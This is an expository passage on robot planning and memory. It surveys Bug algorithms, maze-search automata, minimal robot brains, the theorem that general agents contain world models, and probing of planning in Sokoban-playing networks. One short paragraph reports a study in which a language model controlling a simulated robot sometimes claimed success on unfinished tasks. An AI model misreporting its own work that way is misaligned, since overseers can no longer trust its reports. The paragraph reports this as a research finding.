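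A robot that has a planner won't necessarily follow the plan. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) points out that the fast policy usually receives the camera images as well as the plan, and nothing in ordinary training forces it to use the plan. Suppose the robot picks up the cup in every training example with a cup on the table. The policy can learn to do this from the image alone. If a later plan is to leave the cup and take the spoon, the robot may pick up the cup anyway. An observer who read the plan would have the wrong explanation of what the robot did.

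Plans can also fail because the planner's information about the world is wrong, as Shakey's was when somebody closed a door. Shaji and colleagues used a language model to control a simulated robot in a two-room home. One task was to put a mug, a box and a cube on the shelves of a cupboard, and another was to swap two objects. The model called tools to look around, move, grab and place things, and each tool reported whether it had worked. No other program tracked where everything was, so the model had to. It could complete structured tasks and adjust its plans, but it sometimes reported success when the task was not done. Failure reports of the kind Gat wanted from his controllers help only if the layer above uses them.

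*$\tau_0$-VLA* (2026) comes closest to building Kirsh's distinction into a robot. Its upper level handles routine decisions directly and uses a world model only when evaluating the consequences of a choice would help, much as ATLANTIS used its deliberator. This saves computation, but the robot has to judge when prediction is worth the computation, and it could mistakenly treat a dangerous choice as routine.

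The upper level of τ₀-VLA also has a memory, and *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* trains a robot to keep track of its progress in words. Even a task with no difficult choices can require this kind of memory. If a robot has to put two scoops of coffee into a machine and close the lid after each one, the scene may look the same after the first scoop as after the second. The robot can decide whether to add another scoop by remembering how many it has added, but not by predicting what another scoop would do.

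## How much memory a single task requires

A robot that counts scoops of coffee needs memory but no prediction. For tasks this simple, researchers can sometimes prove the minimum memory required, which tests Brooks's position more strictly than building another robot that works.

### One bit in a corridor

Suppose a robot starts at the foot of a T-shaped corridor. A light comes on at random to its left or right, showing which arm of the T holds a reward. The robot drives up the corridor, leaving the light behind, and reaches a junction that looks the same whichever side the light was on.

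A controller without memory has only its current readings, and at the junction these carry no information about the light. Whether it always turns left or chooses at random, it finds the reward half the time. A controller with one bit of memory can store 1 for a light on the left and 0 for a light on the right, then turn accordingly. It finds the reward every time, so more memory wouldn't help. Better reflexes can't replace the bit as long as the readings at the junction are identical whichever side the light was on.

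The bit could be a representation, since it stands for the reward's location and the robot uses it for that reason. But "the light was on the left" and "turn left at the junction" describe it equally well, because the robot uses it for only one thing. The bit isn't a world model in the predictive sense. To predict what would happen if it turned the other way, the robot would also need a rule about where each turn leads.

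### Reaching a target without a map

Lumelsky and Stepanov (1987), in *Path-Planning Strategies for a Point Mobile Automaton Moving Amidst Unknown Obstacles*, asked how little a robot needs to reach a target among obstacles it has never encountered. Their robot is a point on a plane. It has its own coordinates and the target's, detects an obstacle only by touching it, and can store a few computer words. The obstacles can have any shape, as long as their boundaries are finite and no two touch.

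Their first algorithm, Bug1, always reaches the target if a route exists:

1. The robot drives straight at the target. If it touches an obstacle on the way, it resets three registers and goes to step 2.
2. It turns left and follows the boundary all the way around. One register stores the coordinates of the boundary point nearest the target so far. The second measures the distance traveled since the robot first touched the obstacle, and the third measures the distance traveled since that nearest point.
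3. Back where it started the circuit, the robot uses the two distances to work out the shorter way to the nearest point, and goes there. If the straight line from that point to the target leads into the obstacle, no route exists and the robot stops. Otherwise it leaves the obstacle and returns to step 1.

The robot can't circle forever. It always leaves an obstacle at a point nearer the target than where it arrived, and it meets any further obstacle at a point nearer still. It therefore never returns to an obstacle it has left, and the model allows only a finite number of obstacles within a given distance of the target.

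This also limits the length of the path. The straight stretches add up to no more than *D*, the distance from start to target. At each obstacle, the robot makes one full circuit and then at most half of another. The total is at most *D* plus 1.5 times the combined perimeter of the obstacles that lie at least partly within *D* of the target. For a distance of 10 and one obstacle with a perimeter of 8, the limit is 10 + 12 = 22.

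If that obstacle is a square with sides 2 units long, set straight across the middle of the route, the robot drives 4 units to reach it, 8 to circle it once, 4 to get to the far side and 4 to the target, for a total of 20. With a map, it could have steered past a corner and reached the target in about 10.2 units.

But a robot that starts without a map can't guarantee a much shorter path than Bug1 does. Lumelsky and Stepanov prove that, for any algorithm, there is a scene that forces a path at least as long as *D* plus the obstacles' full perimeters, minus an arbitrarily small amount. With the numbers above, that would be about 18. The proof also covers robots that have plenty of memory and draw a map as they go, as long as the map is still incomplete. On a first trip, drawing a map could therefore improve the guarantee by at most half a perimeter per obstacle. It could help far more on a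 second trip through the same scene, because Bug1 would make the whole circuit again.

Bug1 also does a little planning. In step 3, the robot compares the lengths of two routes before taking one, so it briefly has a very small world model of two numbers about one obstacle. The roboticist Steven LaValle (2020) points out that without this comparison, the robot might go nearly all the way around the obstacle a second time, and the factor of 1.5 would become 2. The limit in the example would rise from 22 to 26, but the robot would still reach its goal.

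A second algorithm, Bug2, doesn't require the robot to circle the whole obstacle. The robot leaves the obstacle as soon as it meets the original line from start to target again, provided that it is now nearer the target and the obstacle doesn't block the line ahead. On the square, this gives a path of only 12. If the obstacle is maze-like and the line crosses it ten times, the robot may have to pass the same stretch of wall up to five times.

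Both algorithms need accurate position information. Allen's running total of its own movements would not be good enough, because it went wrong whenever a wheel slipped. The algorithms also need a flat surface, where a robot that hits an obstacle can only go around it to the left or right. In three dimensions, there are infinitely many ways around an obstacle.

### Searching a maze

A robot that has no coordinates for its target can't use Bug1 to find it. It has to search everywhere, and no fixed amount of memory is enough to do this in every maze. Lothar Budach proved in 1978 that for any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, some maze contains a place that it never visits.

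Budach showed that no single automaton of fixed size can handle mazes of every size and shape. A builder with the floor plan of a particular maze could still give an automaton enough states to cover all of it, much as Herbert's rules for getting home suited a building that the robot's designer knew.

The weakness is easiest to see in a long, featureless corridor. An automaton with 100 states must repeat a state within 100 steps, and since its readings stay the same, it then repeats the same moves. It cannot distinguish places that differ only in how far along the corridor they are. The proof is much harder, because real mazes have corners and dead ends that the automaton can use to get its bearings. *Impact of memory size on graph exploration capability* (Fraigniaud, Ilcinkas and Pelc, 2007) showed that a polynomial increase in the number of states is enough to let automata explore strictly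 more graphs. But by Budach's theorem, no finite number of states is enough for every maze.

Manuel Blum and Dexter Kozen found in the same year that the automaton needs surprisingly little help. One counter that can hold arbitrarily large numbers is enough. LaValle (2020), in *Algorithms for maze searching*, explains the method for mazes made of square tiles. Whichever direction the robot faces at the start counts as north, and the robot keeps track of two things:

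- its latitude, meaning how many tiles north or south of the start it is
- when it has followed a wall back to the same place, whether it went around clockwise or counterclockwise.

Only the latitude needs the counter. A clockwise loop that doesn't cross itself has four more right turns than left turns, and a counterclockwise loop has four more left turns than right. The robot can count turns modulo 3, adding one for each right turn and subtracting one for each left. Starting from 0, the count ends at 1 for a clockwise loop and 2 for a counterclockwise loop (LaValle's page reverses these results), so three states are enough to tell the loops apart.

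With this information, the robot can identify one point on each obstacle, the westernmost of its southernmost corners. It then behaves as if a thin wall ran south from that point to whatever is below. These imaginary walls join all the obstacles to the outer boundary, so the robot can follow every wall in one loop instead of circling a single obstacle forever. It covers the remaining tiles by zigzagging between the walls. By the end, the robot has visited every tile without a map and would have found any object in the maze.

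In a maze of 1,000 by 1,000 tiles, a map with one bit per tile takes a million bits, while the latitude can only be between −999 and 999, which fits into 11 bits. A larger maze needs a larger counter, so the method doesn't contradict Budach's theorem. The few computer words that Bug1 stores must also be longer in a larger scene, because coordinates take more digits.

### Markers in place of memory

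Blum and Kozen also showed that an automaton does not need the counter if it has two markers that it can put down, find again and pick up. A single marker is not enough.

A blank marker can store information by its position. In a maze of a million tiles, it could be in any of a million places, so its position can store about 20 bits. Two markers could store the number 7, for example, by lying seven tiles apart, and the robot could add 1 by moving one of them a tile farther away. The automaton stays the same size, while the storage available to it grows with the maze.

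This supports Brooks's view that a robot can use the world instead of an internal store. However, the search still depends on stored information, which the markers only move outside the robot. The robot also has to travel to a marker to read it, and somebody else may have moved it. Herbert didn't have to travel to its marker, which was the can it carried.

Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, applied the same idea to programs that learn by trial and error. Besides moving, their program can set and clear bits outside itself, which it reads along with its sensors. In one task, a cart shuttles between a loading point on the right and an unloading point on the left, but it can't detect whether it is loaded. One bit is enough for this task if the cart sets it when unloading and clears it when loading. The cart then drives right while the bit is set and left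 while it is clear.

The part of the program that chooses actions has no memory, although the cart as a whole does. Peshkin and colleagues call their approach stigmergic, a term for activity that changes the surroundings in ways that guide later activity, as when a group of robots marks or moves things.

More bits also make learning harder. If changing a bit is a separate action, each bit adds an action and every change takes up a step. A program with two movements and three bits then has five actions to choose from. If the program can change bits while it moves, each action combines a movement with a setting for all the bits, which makes sixteen actions.

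### When two situations look the same

A robot with no storage of either kind can do very badly, even if only two situations look alike. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) proves this with an example. The world has two states that produce the same reading, and the robot has two actions, A and B. A is right in one state and B in the other. The right action earns a reward and switches the world to the other state. The wrong action brings an equal penalty and changes nothing.

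With a payoff of 1 and a run of 100 steps, different controllers would get these totals:

| Controller | Total |
|---|---|
| Can detect the true state | 100 |
| Alternates between A and B | 98 at worst |
| Chooses at random each time | 0 on average |
| Always takes the same action | −98 at best |

A controller that always takes the same action is right at most once, then stays stuck in the state where that action is wrong. Raising the payoff can make the performance gaps arbitrarily large, so a slightly worse view of the world can sharply reduce a robot's performance.

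Acting at random partly substitutes for memory. A robot stuck at a box, for example, might get past it if it sometimes turned at random. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend random policies for learners without memory, although their example shows that these policies can still earn far less reward than a robot could if it could detect the true state.

Alternating between actions A and B takes one bit of memory, which stores the last action and never a sensor reading. This works because A always leaves the world in the state where B is right, whichever state it was in before, and B always leaves it in the state where A is right. After the first step, the bit therefore also records the state of the world accurately. If the actions had different effects, the same bit could be useless.

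Even when a good memoryless policy exists, it may be hard to find. Peshkin and colleagues cite a proof by Michael Littman that finding the best one is NP-hard, which means that in the worst cases the computation required by every known method grows explosively with the size of the problem. They add that memoryless policies often do fairly well in practice. A controller that needs little computation to run can therefore still take a great deal of work to design, whether by a person, by evolution or by a learning program.

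### Moving instead of remembering

Stefano Nolfi works on robots that develop their skills through artificial evolution. His *Behavior and Cognition as a Complex Adaptive System* describes a small wheeled robot that had to find a cylinder and stay near it in a walled arena of 60 by 35 centimeters. The robot's infrared sensors often gave much the same readings near a wall as near the cylinder, so a program that tried to classify each reading would have made many mistakes. However, the robot could change the readings by moving.

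Nolfi varied the controllers at random and kept those that spent the most time near the cylinder. In every repetition of the experiment, the result amounted to four rules:

- If nothing is in front, go forward.
- If something is in front, go back.
- If something is on the right, turn left.
- If something is on the left, turn right.

None of these rules distinguishes a cylinder from a wall, but they produce different behavior near each. When the robot turns left beside the cylinder, its new position produces a reading that makes it turn right, which leads to another left turn, so the robot rocks back and forth in place. Beside a wall, a left turn produces a reading that triggers another left turn. The robot keeps turning until the wall is no longer in front of it, and then drives off.

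Nolfi's laboratory, the Laboratorio di Robotica Autonoma e Vita Artificiale, reports that a network whose sensors connect directly to its motors is enough for this task. An observer would naturally say that the robot had recognized the cylinder. If it did, its recognition consisted of staying near the cylinder. The robot had no internal state that differed between the two objects in a way another part of its program could use. A robot that had to report what it had found would need such a state.

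The solution also depends on exactly how sharply the robot turns for a given reading, because small differences add up until the robot no longer stays beside the cylinder. A cylinder of another width might therefore require different settings.

A robot can also use movement to get around the proof about the T-shaped corridor. The proof assumes that the readings at the junction are identical, but a robot could drive close to the left wall after a light on the left and close to the right wall after a light on the right. Its position in the corridor would then store the bit, and at the junction it could tell which way to turn from which wall was nearer.

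Carvalho and Nolfi (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, evolved robots in a double T-maze and found broadly similar strategies. The robots always came to use their position relative to the maze to preserve information they would need later. Relying on position in this way made it easier for them to develop internal memory. This is evidence against treating reflexes and memory as rival designs, at least in evolved robots.

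Nolfi (2002), in *Power and Limits of Reactive Agents*, likewise argues that there are many intermediate cases between purely reactive agents and purely representational ones. In one example, a later experiment he ran with Onofrio Gigliotta, a robot made repeated laps along the walls of a small maze and had to signal whenever it returned to a place where it had earlier found a black disk. Its network had two internal neurons, whose values drifted slowly toward a level that depended on the current sensor readings. The readings changed before the values reached that level, so the values preserved a trace of what the robot had recently sensed, in what order and for how long.

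After a few laps, each place in the maze had its own pair of values. Nolfi calls this a spatial representation, which seems fair, since the robot used the values to tell where it was. But they depended on the robot going around the same way each time. If it had turned back halfway, the order of the readings would have changed, and the values might no longer have matched the places. The two values also only track position along a fixed route, so they can't be used to compare that route with another.

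### The smallest sufficient brain

Each of these examples relies on an argument specific to its task. *The Limits of Learning and Planning* (2022) looks for a general method. It takes the robot's body and a set of tasks as fixed and examines what the robot's "brain" must preserve. The paper describes the brain as a set of internal states with rules for moving between them as the robot acts and senses. Such a system is minimal sufficient if it can do the tasks but would fail if anything were removed.

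A robot can forget the difference between two histories if that difference will never affect what it should do. In the T-shaped corridor, it can forget how long the drive took and how bright the light was, but it must remember which side the light was on, because that determines which way it should turn. The histories therefore fall into two groups, which one bit is enough to distinguish.

Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains*, prove that such minimal systems exist in a very general setting, and that under some conditions there is essentially only one for a given problem. The limits they derive apply whether the controller is learned, produced by a planning algorithm or designed by a person. A trained network therefore needs at least the minimum, just as a hand-wired robot does, though it may well store far more.

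Sakcak and colleagues distinguish passive tasks, where the system only has to keep track of something, from active ones, where it also chooses what to do. In the corridor, a passenger who has no control over the robot must remember the light to know where the reward is, but the robot itself can stay close to a wall and needs no internal memory. The minimum memory therefore depends on the robot's sensors and possible actions as well as on the task.

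To calculate the minimum memory, a researcher also needs a description of the robot's surroundings and of how they respond to its actions. This description is a world model, so a proof that the robot doesn't need one will usually have used one. *The Limits of Learning and Planning* stresses that the description isn't given to the robot.

The minimum memory can change if the robot is given more tasks. In the corridor, one bit is enough because the reward is always the same. If the robot might later have to return to the place where it saw a red door, it has to remember the door, even though the door didn't matter for the first task.

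## Whether pursuing many goals requires a model

A robot that may later have to return to a red door must remember the door, and each further task can add something else to remember. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that for an agent competent at enough tasks of the right kind, these requirements together amount to a world model. An observer can then work out the effects of the agent's actions by giving it goals and watching what it does. Richens and colleagues contrast this result with Brooks's *Intelligence Without Representation* and conclude that every route to a general agent requires learning a model.

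### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent can always tell which state it is in. Each action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, regardless of what happened earlier. Mathematicians call this a fully observed Markov process. The agent must have at least two actions, and it must be possible to get from any state to any other.

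Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximate list of these probabilities. Such a list is enough to predict the result of any sequence of actions, so it is a model in the predictive sense, which is much more than the good regulator theorem requires.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or to take a certain action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form chains, such as cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to the charger. A goal can also include alternatives, such as a maintenance robot having to either repair a machine or alert an engineer. A goal's depth is the number of simple goals in its longest chain, so the cleaning goal has a depth of three.

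The agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A failure rate, δ, limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.25, this agent must achieve it with probability at least 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. This limit, called a regret bound, must hold for every goal up to some depth *n*. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works or how it learned, except that it never chooses at random.

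### Reading a probability from choices

Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens 70% of the time and then swings shut. An experimenter who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can flash a green light and then open the door at most *r* times in 10 tries, or flash a red light and then open it more than *r* times in 10 tries.

The robot can't influence how often the door opens. It can only pick the more likely alternative, and the color of the light shows which one it picked.

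| *r* | Chance of at most *r* openings | Chance of more than *r* | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Green |

The experimenter raises *r* from zero and sees the light change from red to green at 7. The published procedure subtracts a half and divides by the number of tries, giving an estimate of 0.65. A variant used in proving the general error bound omits the half and gives 0.7. With ten tries, any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same change at 7, so a more exact estimate requires goals with more tries.

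A less competent robot's choices give a less precise estimate of the probability. If δ is 0.5, the robot may choose an alternative only half as likely as the other. It could therefore flash green at 6, because 35 percent is more than half of 65, or still flash red at 7, because 38 percent is more than half of 62. But it can't flash green at 5 or red at 8, because that would mean choosing a 15 percent chance over an 85 percent one. The switch must come at 6, 7 or 8, which still places the probability at roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

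The experimenter can repeat this for every combination of state, action and next state. If *P* is the true probability, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of each estimate is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each try adds two steps to the goal and the light adds one, so ten tries make a goal of depth 21. For the sticky door and a perfect agent, the limit on the error is √(0.42/20), or about 0.14. With 1,000 tries, it falls to about 0.014. For an agent that is nearly perfect on very deep goals, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√*n* + 1/*n*.

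Even a poor agent reveals a lot if its goals are deep enough. When δ is 0.9, an agent need only succeed a tenth as often as the best one. If it meets that standard for goals of depth 1,700, the error for the sticky door is at most 0.05.

The limit is less informative for rare events. If the door comes off its hinges once in 100 pushes, the limit at depth 21 is about 0.03, three times the probability. A perfect agent would bet that no such accident would happen in ten tries, so the experimenter would estimate the probability as zero. An agent can therefore be competent at fairly long goals without having learned about unlikely results, including dangerous ones.

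### Why one-step goals reveal nothing

At a depth of one, the formula divides by zero, so it sets no limit. Richens and colleagues prove separately that if an agent only ever has to bring something about at the next step, its choices put no limit on any of the probabilities.

If pushing a door opens it with probability 0.7 and pulling opens it with probability 0.4, an agent with one chance to open the door will push. It would also push if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.02 and 0.01, so its choice shows which action is more likely to work but not how likely either is to work. With deeper goals, the experimenter can adjust the odds of one alternative in small steps until the agent's choice changes.

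Some goals fall between the two theorems, such as "eventually reach the doorway," which has a depth of one but may take many moves. These goals have no deadline, and every state is reachable from every other, so a robot could achieve any of them without a model by wandering at random until it arrived, although this may take a very long time.

### Why single-purpose robots fall outside the theorem

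Herbert's can-collecting task had several steps, but the theorem does not apply to it. The procedure compares an agent's choices under many goals, and Herbert's controller had no input for a goal. Tooth likewise needed a new program for each new task.

The theorem would still apply to a collection of single-purpose robots in a cupboard, together with an attendant who takes out the right one for each goal, if the robots covered enough goals. The experimenter could recover the probabilities from which robot came out and what it did, even though no single robot contained them. Most of the knowledge would have come from whoever built the robots and labeled the shelves, as with Herbert's rules for getting home.

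The theorem therefore doesn't count against the robots Brooks built, but it is relevant to his larger hypothesis that the same approach could account for human intelligence, because people can take on new goals with many steps. Still, the theorem requires only that the information be somewhere in the policy, in any form, so an agent could satisfy it without the kind of central model that Brooks rejected.

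Adapting to changed surroundings takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Richens and colleagues show this by combining their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Tom Everitt. Suppose that whenever a robot presses a button, a lamp comes on and a door unlocks at the same moment. To pursue goals in this building, the robot only has to predict that both will happen. If somebody removes the lamp, the door will still unlock unless the lamp triggered the lock, so the robot now has to know what causes the door to unlock.

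### The experiments

Richens and colleagues tried the extraction in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement.

The experiments used a simpler pair of alternatives than the proof did, a run of successes or a run of failures. For the sticky door, the probability of ten openings in a row is about 2.8 percent, while the probability is 9 percent for two failures in a row and 2.7 percent for three. A perfect agent would therefore choose two failures over ten openings, but ten openings over three failures. The experimenter can use that switch to estimate the door's probability of opening at about 0.72.

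For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 600. For agents with only 500 steps, it fell from 0.171 to 0.155. Deeper goals helped these agents much less, presumably because they had learned the probabilities badly.

Every agent failed completely at some goals. Strictly, this makes δ equal to 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The estimates were still good on average, so the procedure evidently works under weaker conditions than the proof requires.

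However, the researchers built these agents with an explicit model, which the agents used to choose their actions. The extraction procedure had access only to those choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but not that an agent trained without one would acquire one.

### Randomness and hidden states

The original proof excludes agents that choose at random and worlds the agent can't fully observe. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

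An agent's choices are informative only if its failure rate is below one half. An agent that tossed a fair coin to choose between "at most *r*" and "more than *r*" would succeed half the time whatever the value of *r*, since exactly one of the two comes true. Its failure rate would be at most 0.5 even when compared with an agent that always succeeds, yet its choices would give no information. An agent with a lower failure rate has to favor the likelier alternative whenever the gap between the two probabilities is large, so the experimenter can look for the value of *r* at which its preference changes.

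The guarantee is weaker for an agent that sometimes chooses at random. For the sticky door with 100 tries and δ at 0.2, the limit on the error is about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for an agent that never chooses at random.

Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals an agent must master. The goal "at most six openings in ten tries" covers 848 different orders of success and failure, and the original definition treats each as a separate alternative. Cifuentes proves that goals with only two alternatives, a run of successes or a run of failures, are enough for agents that don't choose at random. These goals resemble those in the earlier experiments. The error also shrinks faster, in proportion to log *n*/*n* instead of 1/√*n*.

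The extension to hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that the agent never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals require little skill at navigation. With no deadline, the agent can reach the door by moving at random. Only its first decision matters, the choice between the two alternatives, and to choose well it needs the right probability and some arithmetic.

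This result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to detect that it has. If the goals referred to observations, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could perform perfectly without knowing anything about that world. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent lost something by taking longer. Both conditions matter in practice because real robots usually have to recognize when they are done, and their batteries run down.

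### Whether the agent uses the model

The main objection to the theorem is that a model somebody can recover from an agent's choices need not be one the agent uses.

Suppose a programmer knows every probability in the 20-state world, works out the right choice for each of the experimenter's questions, and stores the answers in a table. There are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With about ten questions on each, the table would have some 20,000 entries, plus a few hundred for getting from any state to any other. An agent that only looked up its actions in this table would perform perfectly on these goals, and the experimenter could extract all 2,000 probabilities from it. But, as with Schoppers's stored plans, no part of the agent could predict what an action would do.

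Richens and colleagues concede that they have proved only that a model exists in the policy, "not its specific use" for planning or anything else. Zhu describes the relationship in terms of probability, with a policy predicting actions from a situation and a task, and a world model predicting results from a situation and an action. The theorem shows that a good enough set of action predictions determines the predictions of results. Whether the agent can itself predict results depends on how it is built.

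The objection is weaker against an agent that can handle nearly any goal. By Cifuentes's count, ignoring constant factors, the 20-state world has about 2⁴²⁰⁰ goals of depth 21 with only two alternatives. No agent could store a separate answer for each, so an agent competent at all of them must calculate its answers from something much smaller. A set of 2,000 probabilities and a method for reasoning from them would be enough. This is a practical argument rather than a proof, because some other compact method might exist. But by the theorem, any such method would have to contain the same information.

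The probabilities also don't depend on an observer's interpretation, unlike a thermostat's beliefs under Virgo and colleagues' theorem. Any experimenter who follows the procedure can estimate the door's actual behavior, with a known limit on the error.

If an agent acts consistently on a mistaken model, the same procedure recovers that mistaken model. A robot that wrongly expects the door to open nine times in ten would switch at 9 instead of 7.

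### Planning in networks trained without a model

Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it uses a model. The most detailed work of this kind concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player has to push each box across a small grid with walls and onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the puzzle unsolvable.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that only plays Sokoban. It has a single goal, and it can't always get from one state to another because some moves can't be undone. If it has a model, that is because a model was useful and training happened to produce one.

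The agents in these studies are neural networks with a design called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Their training was "model-free", meaning that they learned from reward by trial and error, without any component built to predict what an action would do. The networks could still have learned to make such predictions themselves.

A DRC network's internal state is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. The network updates this state in three steps, called ticks, before every move. It solves more puzzles when it gets extra ticks before its first move, which looks like planning but could have other causes.

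According to *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), an agent that plans must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts.

The researchers began with linear probes, simple formulas fitted to read a fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and another predicted whether a box would leave it and which way. The probes were far more accurate than similar formulas applied to the picture of the board, so the network had already computed something about its future moves. The predictions for a whole board usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

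The researchers then watched the network extend these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some examples, it dropped a route that led nowhere and formed a longer one. When they made the agent wait for five moves, the routes matched its later behavior more and more closely over the 15 extra ticks. During training, the agent did not benefit reliably from waiting until the probes could read its routes well.

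A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so the researchers also tested whether changing the agent's internal state would change its route. They designed 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. They changed its internal state by adding numbers that stood for "never" along the short route and for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried adding random numbers of similar size.

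| Layer altered | Agent's route: learned numbers | Agent's route: random numbers | Box's route: learned numbers | Box's route: random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random numbers worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between repetitions, so the figure for boxes in the first layer is not very impressive. The other figures are strong evidence that the routes guide the agent. Richens and colleagues warn that using such interventions to show that an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning, because it assumes that the agent responds competently when its representations change. Here, though, the researchers measured the response.

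The interventions show that the agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates these plans by predicting their consequences came mainly from individual examples. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked for the mechanism in the weights of another DRC network.

They found that probes were unnecessary. Each of the 32 numbers for a square belongs to a channel, which holds the same kind of information across the whole board, and 59 of the network's 96 channels store parts of routes. A high value in a "right" channel, for instance, means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds a route in the following way:

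1. It raises the values on a few squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. Fixed patterns of weights extend each route. If a box on one square is to go right, the weights raise the "right" value on the next square to the right, which is where the push would leave the box. Other weights let a route turn, but they are weaker, so routes tend to continue straight.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same weights carry these back along a route that runs into an obstacle and erase its last steps, so another route can take over.
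4. If two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger wins.

The second step contains a small prediction, because the weights encode which square a push leads to. Taufeeque and colleagues call these weights part of a learned transition model, a model of how actions change the world. They are only part of one because they cover movements between neighboring squares, not everything that could happen on the board.

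To test their reading of the channels, the researchers erased what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier moves, and the share of puzzles the network solved fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. Because the route channels outnumber the others, the researchers also erased a random 37 of the route channels, which reduced the share by 41.3 percent.

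They could also change the agent's next action 88.1 percent of the time by altering the channels for box and agent movements. Altering the channels that only pass on the next action worked 99.7 percent of the time, but that is weak evidence about whether the agent plans.

The channels that store moves further ahead provide stronger evidence. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, one after the other, the network stores the second box's move in a separate long-term channel until the first box has passed. A controller that only reacted to the current board would not need to do this.

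Taufeeque and colleagues also used their account to make the network solve a level much larger than any it had trained on. Its training boards were all 10 by 10 squares, where routes are short. They multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, which made longer routes stable, and the agent solved a 40 by 40 level. This was a single level, but the change would have been hard to find without understanding how the network builds its routes.

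The network chooses between routes more crudely than a planner does. Each move slightly reduced the agent's reward in training, so it should prefer short routes, and it usually does. But the values in the channels don't record how long a route is. The routes grow a few squares per tick, so the shorter one normally connects first and suppresses the other. The researchers exploited this to get the agent to take the longer of two routes.

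This still meets most of the definition of planning. Before it moves, the network represents alternative routes and discards those its predictions rule out. It compares the rest by letting them compete, without scoring each one's result, but STRIPS did not score its plans either.

Sokoban suits this kind of network unusually well because the effects of a push are local. The network has a matching set of numbers for every square and applies the same weights everywhere, so it can learn once what moving right does and reuse this across the board. A robot with a camera has no such grid. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar mechanisms in four more separately trained networks, but all had the same design and played the same game. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different type of network playing Sokoban, and in a DRC agent playing a simplified Pac-Man. They leave open whether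 a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

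## How to tell whether behavior is directed at a goal

The researchers who studied the Sokoban networks could read any number inside them and change it to see what happened. Someone watching an animal, or a robot from another laboratory, usually has only its movements as evidence.

### Braitenberg's vehicles

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg showed how misleading those movements can be. His book *Vehicles* (1984) describes a series of imaginary machines, starting with one that has a single sensor wired to a motor. The next ones have two light sensors at the front and a wheel on each side, each with its own motor. Brighter light makes a sensor's signal stronger, and the signal either speeds up or slows down a wheel.

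Suppose each sensor speeds up the wheel on its own side. A lamp to the left affects the left sensor more, so the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle veers right, away from the lamp. Crossing the wires makes it veer toward the lamp instead. Braitenberg described the four possible machines as if they had characters.

| What each sensor does | What the vehicle does near a lamp | Braitenberg's description |
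|---|---|---|
| Speeds up the wheel on its own side | Turns away, and slows down once it is in the dark | Coward |
| Speeds up the opposite wheel | Turns toward the lamp and hits it at high speed | Aggressive |
| Slows the wheel on its own side | Turns toward the lamp and stops in front of it | Loves the lamp |
| Slows the opposite wheel | Lingers nearby, then turns away and leaves | Explorer |

A later vehicle has four pairs of sensors, for light, temperature, oxygen and organic matter. With suitable wiring, it turns away from hot places and smashes light bulbs. Braitenberg playfully told his readers they would have to admit it had values, and even knowledge. *Braitenberg Creatures* (Hogg, Martin and Resnick, 1991) describes twelve similar machines built from LEGO bricks containing simple electronic circuits.

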